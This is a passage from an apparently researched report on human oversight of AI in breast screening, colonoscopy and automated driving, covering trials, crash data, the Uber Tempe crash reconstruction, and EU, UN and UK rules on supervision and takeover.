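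The study's paired design is good at showing which cancers each reader catches, because all three read the same images, but it is weaker evidence about a clinic that has actually removed one of its radiologists. Every radiologist in the study knew that a colleague would read the same mammogram, so the study can't show whether they would read more or less carefully with the AI as their only partner. The discussions would change too, because a flag from the AI would then contradict one radiologist instead of two. And since every woman had all three readers, the researchers can't compare how many interval cancers each combination would have led to.

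### EDITH and the missing comparison

The gains of 29% in MASAI and 4% in ScreenTrustCAD don't show that sorting first works better than reading separately, because neither study tested one against the other. Each compared its own use of AI with two radiologists. The studies also used different AI systems in different hospitals and measured the gain differently.

The British EDITH trial will include both ways of sharing work. According to its entry in the public ISRCTN registry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the researchers plan to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres and to randomly assign whole clinic days to one of three routines. In the first, two people read each mammogram. In the second, the AI replaces the second reader. In the third, the AI reads first, then one person reads the low-risk mammograms and two people read the high-risk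 ones, knowing what the AI decided. In all three routines, one or more further experts review disagreements. In the third, they also review every mammogram with a very high AI score, whatever the readers think.

The planned analysis compares each AI routine with two human readers, but not the AI routines with each other. The data would allow that comparison, because each centre will use the same AI for both routines. It would be the closest to a direct test of the two sequences, but the routines also differ in how many people read each mammogram. The researchers will also record how long readers have been working and how their performance changes, which could show whether the order affects attention.

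Results are years away. The registry gave a start date of May 2026, but NDTV's *Can AI Detect Breast Cancer Earlier* reported that recruitment began in Cambridge on 23 November 2026. The researchers expect to recruit until November 2028 and will need about three more years to count interval cancers.

When the AI in EDITH can't read a woman's mammograms, for instance because she has breast implants, two human readers will read them instead. In a study in Aberdeen, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the AI's exclusion criteria ruled out about 10% of the examinations sent to it. A software fault had already kept the images of another 4,992 women from reaching it. Among the 10,889 women it did assess, it helped to find 11 cancers in addition to the 106 that the normal routine found. A programme that replaces radiologists with AI still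 needs enough radiologists to read the mammograms that the AI can't read or doesn't receive.

### Images that no radiologist reads

A hospital could go further and let the AI report normal images by itself. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened in PRAIM if nobody had read the mammograms the AI had tagged normal. Radiologists would have had 57% fewer mammograms to read. The adjusted detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15% lower.

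That calculation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining mammograms as they did in the study. They might do better, because cancers would make up about 14 in every 1,000 of the images they saw, instead of 6. In the baggage example, by contrast, the machine made targets rarer and so easier to miss. Whether a machine that goes first makes the human's job harder or easier depends partly on which cases it takes away.

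Autonomous reporting already exists for chest X-rays. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which issues reports on X-rays that it classifies as normal with high confidence and leaves the rest to radiologists. Plesner and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, used past X-rays of 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals to estimate the effect of such a system. The AI flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays and cleared 120 of the 429 normal ones. It would therefore have reported 130 X-rays by itself, about 9% of the total, including ten abnormal ones that it wrongly cleared.

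The AI looks much safer than the radiologists, whose original reports had identified only 72% of the abnormal X-rays, because it also passed most of the normal X-rays to a human. A radiologist can't do that, and it meant the AI saved little labor. The study was retrospective, so no patient's care depended on the AI's reports.

With autonomous reporting, nobody can take over before the result reaches the patient. A hospital can only audit the reports later by checking a sample. An audit can uncover a recurring fault, such as poor performance on images from a new scanner, but it comes too late to prevent the first errors.

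Auditing can also be very slow. In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists found about one cancer per 7,700 mammograms tagged normal. If a screening programme stopped reading these mammograms and had an auditor check 1,000 of them a month, the auditor would find a missed cancer about once every eight months. It could take years to notice that the AI's miss rate had doubled. People are also bad at spotting something so rare. Tracing interval cancers back to the images that the AI cleared would use the whole programme's data, but only after the women had been diagnosed. Dembrower and colleagues wrote in 2023 that there were no quality assurance protocols for detecting a gradual decline in an AI system's performance, and called this a key barrier to using AI in health care.

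### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

If Bainbridge is right about lost practice, people who rely on a machine will do worse without it. The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the live video, but it acts as an adviser, since the doctor sees the same picture and makes every decision. Manfredi, Annicchiarico and Gravante (2026), in *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance*, report that doctors in trials have consistently found more adenomas with this help, but that researchers increasingly worry about overreliance and loss of skill.

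Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. After that, the same doctors worked both with and without AI, depending on the date of the examination. The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

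The fall is large enough to matter to patients, but the study can't establish that AI caused it, because doctors weren't randomly assigned to work with or without AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced. A heavier workload or fatigue alone could have led doctors to find fewer adenomas. The patients in the two periods may also have differed in ways that the researchers' adjustments for age, sex and other factors did not capture.

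Even if AI was the cause, a change of habit seems more plausible than "deskilling", because doctors who have done thousands of colonoscopies are unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like. A doctor used to seeing a box around each growth may search the picture less actively, and may keep doing so when there are no boxes. Regular unaided practice might correct such a habit quickly, whereas a lost skill would need retraining.

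We don't know whether the same thing happens in breast screening, because neither MASAI nor ScreenTrustCAD tested how radiologists performed without AI after using it for a long time. A radiologist who reads separately from the AI still searches every image unaided, which should protect against this kind of habit. But if the AI replaces the second reader, a programme needs half as many readings, and each radiologist may get less practice unless the programme also employs fewer radiologists. To find out how much skill each arrangement preserves, researchers would have to assign radiologists or endoscopists at random to work with or without AI for several months, then test them all without it.

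## Road records and accident investigations

A screening programme eventually learns about many of the cancers its radiologists missed, but a mistake by a car or its driver usually leaves a trace only if it ends in a crash. Fleet records can show how often those crashes happen, and investigators can explain how they happen by reconstructing a few in detail.

Two American agencies supply most of the evidence. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles and requires companies to report certain crashes involving automation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates individual accidents and recommends changes, but it can't impose them and doesn't assign legal blame.

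### Cars whose driver must watch throughout

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises, which makes it a Level 2 system on the SAE scale. Motorhead (2026), a pseudonymous critic of the company, counted NHTSA's reports of crashes in which a Tesla was using driver assistance and an airbag went off in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*. There were 536 on highways and 414 elsewhere from January to September 2026, up 160% and 186% from the year before. Tesla claims that cars using the system have nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers.

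A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven, so the result can depend on which miles are counted. Crashes may rise simply because people use the system more or use it in harder places. City streets and other non-highway roads made up 36% of the system's miles in Tesla's November 2025 report and 42% in its October 2026 report. That shift can't explain the whole increase in crashes, because highway crashes rose too. Total mileage would have had to nearly triple for the highway crash rate to stay the same, and Motorhead argues that crashes rose faster than miles.

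Neither figure measures the software alone, because a person was supervising it. Suppose one car's software would cause a crash every 10,000 miles if left alone, and its drivers prevent 95% of those crashes. A second car's software would cause a crash every 50,000 miles, but its drivers, who have less reason to watch, prevent only 75%. Both cars would crash once every 200,000 miles. Without supervision, the first would crash five times as often as the second. Drivers also choose when to switch the system on, and may avoid it in heavy rain or on roads where it has frightened them.

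The result can also depend on what counts as a crash under automation. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the 2018 crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona. The operator turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, which switched the automation off, so a count limited to crashes with the automation on at impact would leave this one out.

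Finally, a carmaker can report only the crashes it knows about. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) found that Ford's data collection programmes did not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag going off. It also found that manufacturers differed in how many incidents they reported and in their sources of information, and concluded that NHTSA's data are probably incomplete. A company that collects more data from its cars may therefore look worse than one that collects less.

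### Cars that ask the driver to take over

Crash files are least useful for judging Level 3 cars, which let the driver look away until the car issues a takeover request. A regulator would need to know how many requests the car issued, how many the driver answered within the time budget, and what happened when the driver did not. Crash files include only the worst failures, so a low crash count could mean that drivers respond well or that the car seldom issues requests.

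The Tempe records include one successful takeover on request. About 19 minutes before the crash, the test car sounded an alert because its automation was switching off, and the operator took control three seconds later. That delay is close to the average in the pooled simulator experiments, though it is only one response.

### Robotaxis with someone aboard

Companies that test robotaxis often put an employee in the car to intervene. Between September 2016 and the fatal Tempe crash in March 2018, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents with the automation on. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. In two, passing pedestrians vandalised it. In the other two, the test car hit a bent post that stuck out into its lane, and it hit a parked car after the operator had taken over to avoid an oncoming vehicle. None of these incidents resembled the fatal crash, so they gave little warning of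 it.

By autumn 2026, NHTSA had 43 reports about Tesla's robotaxis in its file on automated vehicles, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*. The median speed before the crash was 1 mph and the highest was 29 mph. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* gives Tesla's own total of 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October, with no injuries.

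Dividing the 43 reports by the 3.11 million miles would give a meaningless result, because the reports include crashes with a safety monitor aboard and go back to 2025, while Tesla's mileage leaves out all trips with a monitor. Without the monitored miles, nobody outside the company can work out whether the monitors make the cars safer.

The mileage is also still small. Even with no injuries in 3.11 million miles, the true rate could be as high as about one per million miles, at 95% confidence. In July, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reported an earlier, weaker claim. A record of 380,000 miles with no notable incident is compatible with a true rate as high as one every 127,000 miles, and the record depends on what Tesla considers notable.

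Crashes of Tesla's Cybercab, a car built for robotaxi service, appear in two NHTSA files. The file for automated vehicles lists four, all in Austin at 5 mph or less and none with injuries. The Level 2 file lists four more, from test cars with a human driver and Tesla's driver assistance switched on. They include a collision at 53 mph on a Philadelphia highway and two crashes with minor injuries. The test cars also went on faster roads, so this difference doesn't show that the cars are safer without a driver. Tesla withheld the descriptions of the four test-car crashes as confidential, so the public can't tell who was at fault or whether the test driver tried to intervene.

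### Driverless cars that ask for advice

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Archer (2026), in *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities*, reports that data continue to indicate that robotaxis are safer than human drivers, and that a new study found the widest gap in Phoenix. Crash rates for driverless cars reflect the AI's own performance more closely than those for Level 2 cars, because nobody aboard can correct a mistake. But the company still chooses the cities and roads, and people still help the cars remotely.

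A Waymo car contacts a remote agent when it meets an ambiguous situation, and agents don't watch the cars and wait for trouble, according to Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Most remote supervision works differently. Tangermann's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* explains that the agent looks at live pictures from the car's outside cameras and may suggest a lane or a path. But agents mostly answer multiple-choice questions from the car, a spokesperson said in Blaze Media's *In Senate hot seat, Waymo denies overseas 'response agents' secretly operate* (2026).

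Waymo says that the advice usually arrives within seconds, and that the car can reject it and often resolves the question itself before it arrives. The person recommends and the machine decides, which reverses the usual roles when AI is an adviser. Only a special team in the United States can move a car, and then only a stopped one, for a short distance at about 2 mph. Waymo told Congress in February 2026 that the team had never done so outside training.

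About 70 agents are on duty at any time. Tangermann puts the fleet at several thousand cars. If it has 3,000, each agent serves about 43, or fewer if some are parked. As with the robots in the fan-out formula, this works only if requests are short and don't all arrive at once.

A power cut breaks that condition because it turns off traffic lights across a district. Suppose 1,000 cars ask for help in the same minute and each answer takes 30 seconds. The 70 agents would need about seven minutes to answer the last car, which might be blocking a junction. San Francisco had a mass power cut in December 2025. DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*, reports that malfunctions during power cuts and traffic jams on July 4 brought self-driving cars under public scrutiny there. Those malfunctions may have had causes other than a shortage of agents.

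Congress has mostly argued about where the agents are. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate committee in February 2026 that some work in the Philippines. Senator Ed Markey objected that their information could be out of date, that the connection could be vulnerable to cyberattack, and that the company was sending jobs overseas. Representative Buddy Carter asked the Department of Transportation to investigate. Waymo replied that all agents hold a driving licence, that it checks their driving records and screens them for drugs, and that none of them drives the cars.

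The car steers and brakes itself, so a slow connection can't delay its braking, but bad advice from an agent could still send it the wrong way. Wherever the agents work, they also can't correct a mistake if the car doesn't ask for help. SFist's *Some Waymos Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026) reports that people documented more than 20 Waymos in Austin and six in Atlanta passing stopped school buses with their stop signs out, which led the NTSB to open an investigation. If a car wrongly concludes that it may pass the bus, it has no reason to ask, and no agent is watching.

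Tesla's remote operators can take control themselves. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* counts five crashes after they did so, among the 36 robotaxi reports in NHTSA's September release. The cars hit a parked SUV, a dumpster, a tree stump, a metal fence and a construction barrier. They hit the fence at 8 mph, the barrier at 9 mph, and the SUV and dumpster at about 1 mph or less.

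Remote operators presumably take over mostly when a car is stuck somewhere awkward, such as between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV, which may help explain why the share is as high as five out of 36. Tesla doesn't publish how often its operators intervene, so the five failures could have come from fifty attempts or fifty thousand.

### The takeovers that nobody counts

The same gap affects every kind of supervised car. A driver who brakes in time for a pedestrian the car failed to detect drives on, and no regulator hears of it. To estimate how reliably people catch an AI's errors, researchers need to count both the errors people catch and the ones they miss. Crash files include only the missed errors that led to a collision.

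A company can collect more detail about each takeover. Uber's operators used a tablet to mark each one as critical, meaning potentially hazardous, or as a response to odd but harmless behaviour by the car. But some takeovers are needless, so counting them doesn't measure how often operators prevented a crash. Engineers would have to replay the sensor data through the software to estimate whether the car would have stopped by itself. They would also depend on operators to mark each event, and operators can't mark events they miss while looking elsewhere.

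### Six seconds in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's own automated driving system was approaching at about 44 mph, with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise it. The NTSB reconstructed what followed from the car's data and video of the operator.

| Seconds before impact | What the software concluded | What the car and the operator did |
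|---|---|---|
| 6 | Nothing detected yet | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | The car continues, about 350 feet from Herzberg |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | No change |
| 4.2 | A vehicle, standing still | No change |
| 3.9 | A vehicle, moving along the next lane | The car comes out of a curve |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between a vehicle and an unknown object | No response to her |
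| 2.6 | A bicycle, standing still | No response to her |
| 2.5 | A bicycle, moving along the next lane | No response to her |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, directly in the car's path | It is too late to steer around her; the software holds back the brakes |
| 1 | No change | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Still in the car's path | An alarm sounds and the car plans to slow down gradually |
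| 0.02 | No change | The operator turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

The car hit Herzberg, who died at the scene. The operator first braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors had detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the software could not predict her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It assumed that unknown objects would stay still and that vehicles and bicycles would usually follow their lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

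The second failure was in the braking. Uber had limited the automation to braking at 0.71 g, although the SUV could manage about 0.92 g on that road. If avoiding a hazard required braking harder than the limit, the software waited one second before acting, in case it was a false alarm or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator during the wait. Afterward, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the SUV gradually, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe. The operator therefore got her first warning 0.2 seconds before impact.

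### What Uber had removed

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber switched both off whenever its own automation was driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes weren't designed to handle commands from both systems. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg might have walked. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact. Even if the driver hadn't reacted, the car would have avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British testing centre, Thatcham Research, got similar results with a real Volvo and a dummy.

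Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to take notes on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person with a simpler tablet, which let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people. A second person can spot hazards and makes it harder for the driver to watch television.

The remaining safeguard was the camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after somebody reported a possible violation. Uber had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management.

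After the crash, Uber reversed most of these decisions. It changed the frequency of its radars so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, ended the one-second wait, and put a second person back in the car. It also installed a camera that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. In Uber's own simulation, a later version of the software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car for her.

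### Could an attentive operator have stopped?

Police returned four nights later and found that an officer driving the SUV could see a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet. This was an easy test, because the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew somebody would be there. But the NTSB's investigators also judged the street lighting good enough for an operator to see her, although the dark video from the car's cameras shows her only in the last two seconds.

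The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve, or within 3.5 seconds after the car first detected Herzberg. It concluded that such an operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and react, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

That may be too optimistic for someone supervising a machine. The operator had completed this route 73 times with the automation on and might have expected the car to brake, as did the drivers in the test-track study who hit an obstacle they were looking at. An operator watching the road would have been much more likely to avoid the crash than one watching a phone, but might still have failed.

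### Two Fords and three stationary cars

The NTSB's latest investigation of driver assistance concerns BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, which allows hands-free driving on certain highways but requires the driver to watch the road. Two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using it hit stationary cars at night in early 2024. In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford travelling at about 75 mph hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later in Philadelphia, a Ford travelling at 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone hit a stationary Hyundai and pushed it into a Toyota, killing the drivers of the Hyundai and the Toyota. The records show that neither the Fords nor their drivers braked or steered before impact.

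In both cases, a car ahead of the Ford swerved out of the lane moments before the crash, much as the lead vehicle did in the test-track experiment.

BlueCruise allows hands-free driving at up to 80 mph, but above 65 mph its cruise control is designed to ignore vehicles it has never detected moving. Ford explained that at those speeds the car could too easily mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped vehicle and brake for no reason. The owner's manual contains general warnings but doesn't mention this limit. Automatic emergency braking is a backup, though Ford told the NTSB that it did not expect current systems to react to a stationary vehicle in conditions like these.

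Software that brakes readily will sometimes brake for nothing. Ford and Uber both dealt with this by making their software brake less readily and relying on the driver to handle real hazards. Their drivers got no signal that this was left to them.

Ford's system used a camera to check where the driver was looking, but it issued an alert only after five continuous seconds of looking away. A car at 75 mph travels about 550 feet in that time. A brief glance at the road restarted the count, so a driver could repeatedly look at a screen for four seconds at a time without triggering an alert. The system also couldn't distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight.

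The NTSB attributed the San Antonio crash to distraction, probably by the car's navigation system, and to overreliance on the automation. In the Philadelphia crash, it found that the driver was impaired by alcohol, that cannabis perhaps worsened the impairment, and that the driver was probably also using a phone. It also criticised Ford for letting drivers use BlueCruise with emergency braking switched off and for allowing excessive speed in a work zone. In its recommendations to Ford and the government, the NTSB called for better driver monitoring, stronger standards and automatic crash reporting. It wants Ford's cameras to add up short distractions over a longer period instead of restarting the count after every glance.

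### A careless person or an impossible job

Crashes like these can be explained either by a careless person failing to do a reasonable job or by the company giving people a job they can't do reliably.

The evidence of carelessness in Tempe is strong. The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. The stream began a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so boredom on that drive can't have made her start it. Uber had trained her for at least three weeks, banned phones, and told operators to keep their hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake. She later told investigators that she had been using the work tablet, but the tablet's records contradict this. The Philadelphia driver was impaired and driving 27 mph over the limit, which would have been dangerous in any car.

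The main evidence against the job itself is that many other people fail at it. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, although it seldom checked. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The Tempe operator had a clean disciplinary record and had recently received a performance award. Earlier in the trip, she had responded within three seconds when the car prompted her. But she failed to watch for a rare event that came without an alert, a task people also did badly in the complacency experiments. The NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and described people as very poor at monitoring automation for failures.

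Crash investigations can't show how common such lapses are, because investigators don't study the trips on which a distracted operator looked up in time or met no hazard. Uber could have found out by reviewing a random sample of its own recordings. Finding that most operators watched the road would have pointed to one careless employee, but if many had been looking down for long periods, hiring someone else would not have solved the problem.

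The operator's carelessness and the weakness of the job probably both contributed to the Tempe crash. The operator broke a clear rule, and Uber had already caught enough people breaking it to know that others would. The weakness of the job matters more for preventing another crash, because a company can't identify every careless driver in advance, but it can leave emergency braking on and respond while a driver is taking a long glance at a phone.

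Prosecutors have mostly focused on the person in the driver's seat. The NTSB named the Tempe operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture, Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors also charged the driver in the Philadelphia crash with homicide while driving under the influence. That case had no trial date when Newsday reported on it.

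Civil courts can divide the blame between a driver and a manufacturer. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held a driver two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash in 2019. The driver had reached for a dropped phone while using Autopilot.

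## What laws and standards require of the human

Courts and prosecutors decide fault after a crash, but laws and standards can set out beforehand what the person must do and what the company must provide. Nearly all of these laws and standards are written for a person overseeing a machine that is acting or has already acted, as when a human monitors an AI and takes over if needed.

### The AI Act's general rule

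The European Union's AI Act has the broadest rule. It covers high-risk AI systems, which include many used in medicine, hiring and policing. The European Commission's *Article 14* (as amended to July 2026) requires the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to choose suitable overseers.

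| Demand on the person | What the two articles require | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | The overseer can monitor the system and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | How long one person may watch, and how many systems |
| Time | Nothing specific | How long the overseer has to react |
| Information | The overseer can understand the system's abilities and limits and interpret its output | Whether the overseer sees the case before the machine's answer |
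| Skill | Competence and training | How much practice the overseer needs at doing the task unaided |
| Authority | The overseer can disregard, override or reverse the output, and can stop the system safely | What happens to an overseer who stops it needlessly |

People can do most of what these rules require if the design is good, but making them aware of over-reliance may achieve little. A provider can warn overseers in a manual or on a screen, yet knowing about a bias doesn't remove it. In the test-track experiment, explicit instructions about the car's limits did not stop drivers from hitting an obstacle they could see.

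The lack of a time limit matters most for moving machines. A stop button satisfies the wording whether the overseer has ten minutes or half a second to press it, although a regulator could argue that oversight isn't effective if the overseer has no time to act.

A hospital could comply with Article 14 whether its radiologists record their own answer before or after seeing the AI's. Radiologists who record theirs first are probably less likely to follow the AI when it is wrong, but the article gives the hospital no specific reason to arrange the work that way.

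### When it starts and what it covers

Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

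A company that put a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Some AI systems now used to read mammograms could therefore stay outside Article 14 for years.

The amendments also weakened a separate duty on training. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they have to support staff in learning about it and do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The stricter requirement that high-risk systems have competent, trained overseers still applies.

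Cars largely fall outside Article 14. The copy of Annex I published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya lists the EU's approval rules for motor vehicles among the laws to which the article doesn't apply directly. The 2026 amendments moved machinery into the same group, but they require the Commission to add corresponding AI requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. A machine that only checks circuit boards for cosmetic defects probably isn't high-risk, because the amending regulation doesn't count quality control unrelated to safety as a safety function.

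### Two people to confirm a match

Article 14(5) adds a specific requirement for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd by comparing it with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act's preamble, also reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, justifies this by the serious consequences of a wrong match and allows one of the two people to be the person operating the system.

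Here, two people independently check the match that the machine proposes. This is not parallel execution, because neither person searches the crowd. They can reject a wrong match but can't find somebody the machine overlooked.

If each person wrongly confirms one false match in ten and their errors are independent, one false match in a hundred gets past both. If both tend to mistake the same lookalikes for matches, the figure could be nearly one in ten. The rule also discards more correct matches, because either person can block one. If each wrongly rejects 5% of correct matches, again independently, the pair rejects nearly 10%.

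Comparing two faces doesn't involve long monitoring and usually allows time for a careful look, so people can do what this rule requires. But the benefit depends on the second person making a real judgment. Article 14(5) requires separate verification but doesn't explicitly bar the second person from seeing the first person's verdict. In Cymek and Manzey's experiments on checking chemicals, second inspectors who saw a reliable partner's results checked far less.

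Police, border, migration and asylum authorities are exempt where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. These authorities are among the most likely users of the technology, and their mistakes can get someone arrested or refused entry.

### Cars that request a takeover

Vehicle rules specify the takeover in more detail. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which are Level 3 systems for motorways and similar roads. Many countries, though not the United States, use UN regulations to approve new vehicle models.

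Under Regulation 157, the driver may look away but must stay available, and the car must check that the driver is in the seat, belted and awake. If the car can predict where the stretch it can handle will end, it must issue a takeover request early enough to stop before that point if the driver does nothing. If something unexpected happens, the car must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem. The warning must intensify within four seconds.

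After asking the driver to take over, the car keeps driving and brakes if a collision is imminent. If the driver doesn't respond, it performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, which usually means slowing to a stop with the hazard lights on. It must wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting this manoeuvre, unless a severe fault requires it to start sooner.

Ten seconds is more than three times the average takeover time in the pooled simulator experiments, though some unhurried drivers have needed more than 20. Under the rule, the car stops if the driver is too slow, but a stationary car in a motorway lane is itself a hazard. A driver who is legally watching a film is also unlikely to notice a mistake that the car doesn't detect.

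### Cars that require constant supervision

UN Regulation 171 covers Level 2 systems and leaves the driver responsible throughout. The car must monitor whether the driver is engaged, for instance by tracking their hands and gaze. If the driver isn't engaged, the car must give increasingly urgent warnings, then stop if the driver still doesn't respond.

Regulation 171 requires the kind of attention that people find hardest to sustain. Its warnings should catch long glances at a phone, which would have helped in Tempe, but they can't correct a driver's belief that the car will brake. To help prevent that belief, the regulation forbids manufacturers to mislead customers about what their systems can do.

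Both regulations change often. The Council of the EU listed them among those up for amendment in June 2026, so some details may differ in the newest versions.

### When liability leaves the driver

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 bases responsibility on whether a person has to monitor the vehicle. A vehicle counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely without anyone monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A car that steers well but needs an attentive driver to be safe doesn't qualify.

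In an authorised car, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who isn't criminally liable for how the car drives itself. That immunity ends when the user takes control, or when the time allowed to respond to a takeover request runs out. The user remains responsible for matters such as insurance throughout. Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates people injured by a car that was driving itself, and can try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

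This is fairer than holding people responsible for a hazard they had permission to ignore. It also gives manufacturers a reason to make takeovers manageable, because authorisation requires a transition period long enough for the user to prepare. The difficult cases will involve people who take over during that period before they understand what is happening. A user who grabs the wheel after three seconds loses immunity sooner than one who waits, which could discourage a quick response. The government has planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

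### Cars with nobody ready to take over

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of a UN Regulation, numbered 185 in the final draft (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), and a Global Technical Regulation, which also suits countries that don't use UN approvals. They are meant to provide common safety requirements and a shared method of validation, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The UN Regulation can take effect only after governments have had at least six months to object.

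Manufacturers must test their systems in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and keep monitoring them after sale. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) adds that they must present a safety case, an organised body of evidence that the system can safely perform the whole driving task. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a blog post by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, says the rules also cover vehicles without a "fallback user", a person ready to take over.

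For those vehicles, the law no longer requires the passenger to pay attention or react quickly. The manufacturer must instead prove that the car can manage without the passenger doing either, which is much harder than proving that a warning works. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, cautions in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that the regulations are a starting point and don't validate the technology.

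### A standard for the handover itself

ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification published in 2024, sets out a framework for making automated AI systems in any field controllable. It covers observing a system's state, transferring control, the cost of a transfer, how to handle uncertainty during a transfer, and ways to test all this. Following it is voluntary for companies unless a law or contract makes it binding.

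Treating the handover as a process with its own risks is useful because there can be a moment when neither the person nor the machine is dealing with the problem. This happened in Uber's test car during the one-second delay before hard braking. A general framework can prompt designers to look for such gaps, but they can't use it to determine how many seconds a driver or a surgeon needs to take over.

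### Oversight judged by results

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter test than the AI Act's list of abilities: oversight passes only if it makes harm less likely or less severe. A trained overseer with a working stop button fails if they never notice an error. The framework grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science.

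They describe three ways for the person to be effective, which they regard as increasingly demanding. In handover, the person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person recognises a bad output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the person relies on the AI only when that is warranted, ideally achieving complementarity, where the two together do better than either alone. The order is debatable for cars, because a driver who gets no takeover request has to detect the error and then take over, all within seconds.

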